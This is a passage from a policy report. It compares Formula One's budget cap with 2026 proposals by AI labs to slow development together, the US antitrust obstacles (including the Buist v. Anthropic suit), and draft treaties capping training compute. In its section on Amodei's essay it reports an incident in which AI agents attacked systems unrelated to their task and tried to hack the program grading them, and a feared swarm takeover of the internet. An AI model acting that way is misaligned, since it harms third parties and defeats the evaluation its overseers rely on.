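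Even so, the FIA announced another rule in October 2026, its third attempt in four years to close the same loophole. From 2027, a new article will target teams whose staff work on the Formula One car while officially belonging to another department (Coop, 2026, *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*). An auditor can trace a part or a payment, but not an idea that an engineer remembers from another job, so the FIA has ended up restricting where people work.

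### Did the racing get closer?

One measure is the share of races that the best team wins.

| Season | Races | Most wins by one team | Share | Teams that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | Mercedes, 15 | 71% | 3 |
| 2020 | 17 | Mercedes, 13 | 76% | 4 |
| 2021 | 22 | Red Bull, 11 | 50% | 4 |
| 2022 | 22 | Red Bull, 17 | 77% | 3 |
| 2023 | 22 | Red Bull, 21 | 95% | 2 |
| 2024 | 24 | Red Bull, 9 | 38% | 4 |
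| 2025 | 24 | McLaren, 14 | 58% | 3 |

The cap explains little of the close racing in 2021. Teams mostly raced cars they had developed in 2020, and the technical rules had been stable for years, which gives slower teams time to copy the leader. New car rules arrived in 2022, meant to help cars follow each other closely. One team understood them much better than the rest, and the next two seasons were the most lopsided in the table. The field then closed up again, as it would under stable rules even without a cap.

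McLaren's rise is a better sign of the cap's effect. From the spring of 2013 until September 2020, only the three biggest spenders, Mercedes, Red Bull and Ferrari, won a race. McLaren then won the constructors' title in 2024 and 2025 with engines bought from Mercedes. That seems unlikely to have happened if its rivals could still have outspent it by a wide margin. But McLaren had also built a new wind tunnel and reorganised its engineers, so the cap is only part of the explanation.

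The sliding scale is even harder to judge. McLaren had the smallest testing allowance at the start of 2025 and won more races than in 2024. Red Bull also had the smallest allowance in 2023 and dominated the season. A leading team can evidently stay ahead for a season or more with 60% of the testing allowed to the last-placed team. Extra tests help most when a team already knows what to try.

### Who kept the money

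Teams became much more profitable. Mercedes's team earned about £15 million after tax in 2019 and £84 million in 2023, while its revenue rose from £364 million to £547 million. Investors also valued teams more highly. Williams sold for €152 million in 2020, and in 2023 a group of investors paid €200 million for 24% of Alpine, valuing the team at more than €800 million.

The extra revenue came mostly from the sport's growing popularity, especially in the United States, and not from the cap. The cap limited how teams could spend it. Football clubs have mostly passed their extra revenue on to players, but a Formula One team at the cap cannot spend more on its car, so it keeps the money or spends it on something the cap excludes. Mercedes kept more than a third of its added revenue as profit.

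Some of the saving came from the staff. One criticism is that ordinary employees lose out, because a team at its limit can raise an engineer's pay only by cutting something else, while it can pay its drivers whatever it likes. Lodi answered that the FIA had deliberately avoided limits on particular kinds of cost, and that teams choose how to use their $215 million. Each team does have that choice, but they all have the same limit, so an engineer who wants a raise cannot easily get one by moving to a rival.

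## The AI labs' 2026 proposals to slow down together, and American antitrust law

Formula One teams obey their cap because the FIA can bar a team from racing. No organization has that power over American AI labs, so the 2026 proposals to slow the AI race came from the companies and their staff. Six days after the most detailed proposal appeared, paying customers sued four AI companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed not to compete.

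### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help. The essay ended with Anthropic's offer that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

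For a joint pause to work, several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic said that one lab pausing alone would only change which lab was in front.

A lab that offers to slow down only if its rivals do gives up nothing until they agree. The offer may still help, because in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a public offer could move the firms towards restraint by changing what each expects of the other.

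In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Employees have some influence because the labs compete for the same few researchers. Amodei later wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could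 take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, whereas today's models are capable enough to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The common rule in Gan's illustrative model adds far more time, 51 months, to the most dangerous stretch.

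Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What it would limit | Who would check | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
| Democratic coordination | The rate of "unchecked AI progress", with common safety standards | The embedded evaluators | Labs in democratic countries, once they agree |
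| Global coordination | Whatever governments negotiate | Unsettled | Governments, including authoritarian ones |

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would check that a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products. This could be a much stronger check than football has had. An evaluator working inside a lab might routinely see the kind of internal messages that outsiders saw at Manchester City only because someone leaked the emails.

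Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in, which does not slow its development. The limit on speed comes in the second step, which requires the participation of its rivals and, for some kinds of coordination, the government. The phrase "unchecked AI progress" also doesn't refer to anything an inspector could count, whereas a football regulator counts euros and the FIA counts wind-tunnel runs.

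### What the rivals endorsed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that the labs need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to the blogger Grech (*Dario Is Right*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed in public (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

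OpenAI made a specific promise about evaluators in these replies, but Musk made none. Altman accepted the aim of pacing in his post without naming a speed, a date or a penalty. These replies are not equivalent to a salary cap, because football clubs that only called wages too high and welcomed auditors would still have no limit on wages.

The companies disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the American government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic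 and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Would the plan shut out competitors?

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department. On 15 September he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

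Amodei's essay gives some basis for the suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is a promise to the leading labs that they will keep their lead. The same doubt about motive arose when Roman Abramovich asked UEFA to limit losses while his club, Chelsea, was already at the top of English football.

Whether a pacing rule shuts out competitors depends on its design. Fixed costs hurt small firms most. If embedded evaluators cost each lab $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. A rule could avoid this by exempting small developers, as UEFA exempted clubs with income below €5 million.

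A limit on speed is harder to judge. If it applies only to the most capable models, the labs behind can catch up, and the leaders lose some of their advantage. If every lab may improve by the same amount each year, a company two years behind stays two years behind. Amodei's proposal refers to "frontier AI companies", which suggests the first version, but the labs would have to write the details, and the second is in their interest.

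Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to who would be in charge of the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

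Karpf also criticizes the comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. A bank takes its supervisors seriously because the government can punish it, but an evaluator invited by a lab can only report a problem. Football supports this argument. Manchester City obstructed UEFA's investigators, and was fined €10 million for it, even though UEFA had the power to ban the club from its competitions, a power METR does not have over AI labs.

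Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still want safety talks and propose a structure for them until Washington offers better leadership.

### Why American law distrusts a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output, as illegal per se. In a per se case the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot justify it. This is harsher than Europe's similar category, restriction by object, because European law still lets the parties try to prove that they qualify for an exemption.

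A company that violates antitrust law can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

Felstead argues that a joint pause by the labs would look to a court like rivals agreeing not to build or sell new products. A court that saw the pause as a limit on output would condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

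He quotes the rule from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about American college football. The NCAA, the main governing body of college sport, had limited how many games could appear on television. The court said such a limit would ordinarily be illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot stage a football season without agreeing on some things. It still struck down the limit. An AI lab can sell a product without any agreement with its rivals, so it has a weaker claim to this more lenient test than a sports league does.

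Even the gentler test may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot defend a restraint by saying that competition itself is unreasonable. The court repeated the point in 2021, after the NCAA defended its limits on benefits for student athletes partly by appealing to wider social aims.

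The labs would need to show that slowing down together benefits competition. They might argue that joint testing builds trust in AI, which leads customers to buy more of it. That argument would work better in an antitrust court than the better reason to slow down, which is to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who aren't the labs' customers.

Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. A judge might well find this persuasive, though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The narrow scope of a pause could matter more. The engineers banned price competition on every project, while labs could agree to stop only when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability.

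American enforcers have dealt with an alleged agreement about the pace of research before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce air pollution. The companies settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the accusation. Their alleged aim, to delay a safety technology, was the opposite of Amodei's. But the case shows why enforcers will not simply trust rivals who decide together how fast a technology should advance.

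### Credible pauses leave evidence

Felstead tests the law on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works as follows:

1. Evaluators test each new model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models.
4. The labs investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

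The legal risk depends on what holds the labs to it.

| Version | Why a lab would comply | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Its contract with the auditor | Higher, because one lab's failed test stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | Its contract with its rivals | Highest, because a court may call it an output limit |

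The version with a shared auditor could still violate antitrust law even if the labs never sign anything together. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five book publishers by making a separate contract with each. A court could see a shared auditor in a similar role if each lab signed because it knew the others would.

Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. Football clubs can publish their rulebook because the law allows them to try to justify it. If labs wrote an equally good rulebook, it might become a plaintiff's main evidence against them.

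Felstead adds that the mere prospect of a lawsuit deters labs. A lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Some joint safety work would probably survive in court, but a cautious lawyer may advise against it anyway.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages, a court order to stop the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

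The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as the confirmation. They also argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew the plan was risky under antitrust law, and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

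Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. His dispute with Amodei, much like Karpf's, is about who should be in charge.

The plaintiffs still have to show what the companies agreed to do. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 ruling in a case against telephone companies, a complaint has needed facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own. Public replies to a public proposal are stronger evidence than similar behaviour, but a promise to admit evaluators is very different from a promise to release models more slowly. The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI, because it rests largely on Musk's three words and Lehane did not name the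 company among OpenAI's partners.

The companies also have a constitutional defence for part of what they said. Under a doctrine that began with a 1961 dispute between railroads and truckers, asking the government to act does not break antitrust law, even if the aim is to hurt a rival. This should protect Amodei's request for a waiver, but it would not protect a private deal made while waiting for the answer, so Lehane's "several weeks" may matter more than the essay.

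To win damages, the subscribers also have to prove a loss. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them for a year. Together they lose $120 million, and the companies owe three times that, $360 million. The 5% is hard to prove because an expert would have to work out how good the models would have been without the agreement, as Burnley's experts had to estimate where Everton would have finished without its overspending.

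No ruling in the case had emerged by early December 2026. If the judge dismissed it early only because the labs had not yet agreed on anything, they would learn little about whether an agreement to slow down would be legal, and that question would return as soon as they made one.

### The administration's answer

Donald Trump rejected pacing within two days of the essay. Grech writes that the president said pacing would give China an advantage, called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take precautions and can protect that lead by controlling chip exports.

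On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, saying that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A company can take all of these steps without slowing down.

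AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, although Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. The wider scope would by itself make a regulator more suspicious. By early December the companies had neither the waiver nor the broader exemption.

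### How American sports leagues cap pay

American sports leagues are subject to the same Sherman Act that puts the AI labs at legal risk, yet they cap players' pay far more openly than European football does. They can do so because the players agree to the caps through their unions.

In 1914 Congress declared that human labour is not an article of commerce and that a union is not an illegal conspiracy. Courts later extended this protection, known as the labour exemption, to agreements between unions and groups of employers, since collective bargaining would be impossible if every joint wage deal counted as price-fixing.

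*Mackey v. National Football League*, a federal appeals ruling of 1976, set out conditions for it. The rule in dispute made a club that signed a player whose contract had ended compensate his old club, much like the FIFA rules that Lassana Diarra challenged. The court said that a restraint on players is exempt if:

- it mainly affects the parties to the bargaining;
- it concerns wages, hours or working conditions;
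- it comes from genuine bargaining between the two sides.

The league lost because it had not really bargained with the players over the rule.

The NBA and its players' union agreed on a salary cap in 1983, which the players accepted in return for a guaranteed 53% of the league's revenue. American football got its cap ten years later, after players gave up their union's bargaining role so that they could sue the league under antitrust law, and won. Both sides then had reason to settle, because the clubs wanted legal protection for a cap and the players wanted more freedom to change clubs.

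The exemption is strong once bargaining has begun. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the clubs had offered reserve players a fixed $1,000 a week. When talks with the union broke down, the clubs jointly imposed that wage. The Supreme Court held that the exemption protected them because the imposed wage had grown out of lawful bargaining.

A cap on pay is hard to defend under American antitrust law unless the workers have agreed to it through a union. To save money, the NCAA limited the pay of certain junior coaches at colleges to $16,000 a year without a collective agreement. In *Law v. NCAA* (1998), an appeals court held that the limit broke antitrust law and that cutting costs did not justify it. The NCAA later paid about $54.5 million to settle. English football's fixed caps in the lower divisions failed for a related reason, because the league had bypassed the body in which it negotiates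 with the players' union.

AI labs have no equivalent of the players' union that could agree to a limit on how fast they develop models. The labour exemption covers terms of work, whereas a slowdown would restrict what the labs sell. The burden would fall on customers and investors, who have no union to bargain for something in return. The 1,200 employees who signed the July statement could not consent on their behalf, even if they formed a union.

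In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large mine owners had agreed to impose high wages on small mines to drive them out of business. The Supreme Court held that labor's exemption from antitrust law would not cover such a deal. If AI staff and the leading labs agreed on safety terms for everyone else in the industry, a smaller lab would have a similar claim.

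The labs also could not cap researchers' pay the way leagues cap players' pay. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed in 2015 to pay $415 million to engineers who said the companies had promised not to recruit each other's staff. A cap on the labs' total spending would raise the same antitrust question, because it would leave less money to pay researchers.

### What the labs can do without an exemption

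Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs can already cooperate on safety to a greater extent than the argument about a waiver implies. Miller sees several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and government oversight.

American law gives companies ways to cooperate with less antitrust risk. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue over a plan. Under a 1984 law, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies register the project. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly sharing information about cyberattacks should not cause antitrust problems. Labs could use these routes to share tests, report incidents to each other and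 study why models misbehave.

Business review letters and the antitrust protections for joint research are a poor fit for an agreement to slow AI development. A letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing, and a pause holds work back rather than producing research. The Defense Production Act comes closer. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies when national defence requires one, and it gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it during the pandemic for medical supplies. But the government would have to sponsor the agreement, and this administration does not want one.

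Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue new guidelines on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have raised AI safety. New guidelines would somewhat reassure the labs' lawyers, but would not bind a court in a case such as *Buist*.

### A law that sets the limit

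Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute. If Congress required every developer to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Legislation would also answer Karpf's objection, because Congress could attach real penalties and would speak for the customers and bystanders whom no union represents. Felstead rated action by Congress the least likely remedy in the near term, and he wrote that before the president rejected the whole idea.

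If a statute set the limit itself, the labs would have nothing to agree on, but if it only encouraged them to work out a limit together, they would still need an express exemption from antitrust law. Similarly, under the European rule, an association's rules escape competition law only if a government keeps effective control of them.

A state could also act. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, which would have been illegal if the growers had arranged it among themselves. Later rulings require a state to set out its policy clearly and actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. A California law on the pace of AI development could therefore protect labs from antitrust claims, although a federal law could override it.

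In November Amodei turned from the waiver to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with at least five elements:

1. requirements to assess risks;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing of the frontier.

Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said it had also taken first steps towards following the other principles, and he described these steps as voluntary and unilateral. Acting alone is the safe way to go first under the Sherman Act because it involves no agreement, but it leaves the company exposed to rivals that don't follow.

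Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from claims for harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He is more sceptical of Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example, because a lab that races to stay in front pushes its rivals to race faster as well as to adopt better safety practices.

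The November proposal partly answers the charge that the labs want to write their own rules. It does not remove the suspicion that they want to keep out new competitors, because a company can gain from a statute as easily as from a private deal, and the law protects its right to lobby for one. Congress would have to decide which developers the limits cover and how fast the labs behind the leaders may move. An American statute would also leave Chinese labs free to continue, so the president's objection about China would remain until governments reached an agreement.

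## Draft treaties that cap compute

Researchers have drafted agreements between governments that would bind both Chinese and American labs. The drafts limit compute rather than spending because chips are harder to disguise than money. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute, cost about $30,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands of similar chips.

Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that can print circuits small enough for these processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A regulator watching a few dozen factories could track nearly every new AI chip.

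Capping compute is less direct than limiting what models can do, but before training a model, a lab can calculate how many FLOP it will use, whereas nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt AI progress, possibly for decades, while Amodei and the other lab heads have talked only of slowing it.

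The United States and China would lead the agreement. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A technical body would check compliance, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

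| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it in advance, and only with listed methods |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place or network | Allowed only in a declared and monitored data centre |
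| Making and selling AI chips | Allowed if inspectors can track the chips |
| Research that would make AI more capable or weaken the checks | Banned or monitored |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, far below what labs already use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. People could go on using them, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but the lower limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues compare the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships.

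If a lab exceeded the limits without permission, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Governments would have 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and bring them into declared data centres. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort other countries could disrupt the offender's AI development.

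### Does the 16-chip limit work?

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second in the draft's standard number format. Chips in a real training run work perhaps half the time, so 16 of them complete about 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

Labs can also train in a less precise number format, in which the chip does twice as many operations a second. The draft counts every operation in whichever format gives the higher total, so 16 chips could reach the limit in two years. Scher and colleagues use this two-year figure, which works out to about 10^15 useful operations per chip per second.

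| Number of H100s | Electricity | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 72 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The site limit protects the ban on large new runs fairly well, because a secret project would have to run for two years without a breakdown or a leak. It protects the ban on further training much less, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips could download an existing model and, in about ten weeks, give it more additional training than the treaty allows.

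Several small sites could also share one training run over the internet. Ten sites of 16 chips would need ten weeks for 10^24 FLOP if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft treats linked sites as one cluster and caps their memory, but inspectors would have to discover the link. Training over slow connections is still less efficient than training in one building, though large companies and small groups are publishing ways to make it more efficient.

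### Higher limits and a cap on electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Those four, all from 2025, are Scher and colleagues' draft, a "pause button" for compute by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on hardware faster than | Licence or monitoring for hardware faster than |
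|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would have let labs keep scaling up for a while. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so a lab at 10^26 FLOP would need about 17 months to reach 10^27. The limits on computing speed could matter more. At Miotti's limit of 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years even if the chips ran nonstop.

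A simpler idea is to limit electricity. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Large data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, so each side could count the other's. The post argues that AI systems need huge amounts of new capacity to build their successors, so even a rough limit would cause a long delay.

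A cap in gigawatts would slow growth without limiting any single training run. One gigawatt powers about a million H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in little more than a day. The cap would also loosen over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. President Trump would have to reverse course to support it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he backed more data centres after a September meeting with AI executives.

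### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have to follow new chips, watch declared chips and find hidden ones. No single method does all of this.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips that buyers already have | Feasible now, with access to the factories |
| Satellite images | Data centres of about 10 MW or more | Smaller sites, or what the chips are doing | In use |
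| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Whether the load is AI or a cryptocurrency mine | Feasible where power companies cooperate |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and plans | Anything that no insider reports | Ready |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether chips are present and switched on | What the chips are computing | Routine in the nuclear industry |
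| Power and network measurements | Signs that chips are training a model | Exactly what they are training | In development |
| Repeating a declared run | Whether the lab described that run truthfully | Runs that the lab did not declare | In development |
| Mechanisms built into chips | What a chip is doing, from a distance | Anything, once the owner breaks the security | Two to five years for a secure version |

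One simple physical method is to connect a data centre's chips with slow cables. Training a model needs much more traffic between chips than running one does, so the data centre can serve customers but can't train a large model efficiently.

The built-in mechanisms are the weakest part of these plans today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof of how a lab trained its model, and that neither is good enough yet to enforce a treaty. A treaty could start without them, because inspectors can switch off a data centre and check that it stays off. But the owner would then lose the business of running existing models, which the draft is meant to preserve.

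Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100s, because these need cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. A site of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government that tried to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

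Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the remainder to about a million, which would still fill more than 60,000 sites of 16 chips each.

The 16-chip limit is far below what inspectors can reliably detect. Detection becomes dependable at roughly 10,000 chips, and a hidden site of that size could break the 10^24 limit in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They suggest that governments could declare the largest sites first, and they rely on whistleblowers and spies for the rest.

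*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how the same problem arose in early 1963, in talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. That summer they banned the tests they could detect from abroad and left underground tests legal. If governments likewise limited only the compute they could detect from abroad, they would set the limit at thousands of chips, not 16.

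### Better algorithms

A compute cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because each year a lab needs less compute to reach the same level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the most recent comparison of the measured rates, draws on four estimates. One is based on the falling price of running open models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, and puts the improvement at 3.22 times a year, with a likely range of 1.5 to 6.8. In another, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year.

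Estimates of algorithmic progress from newer models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and projects about 20 times for the following year. Its estimate includes post-training, the extra training that turns a basic model into one that can reason through problems. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts the rate at around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, since labs rarely publish how much compute they use. These higher figures are the better guide for a treaty because much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, which the older estimates mostly leave out.

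Suppose that building a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 chips can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |

At Ho's rate, the ban would stop protecting anyone after two years, perhaps before secure chip mechanisms were ready. The technical body could lower the limit each year, but the sites it needed to find would soon be too small to detect.

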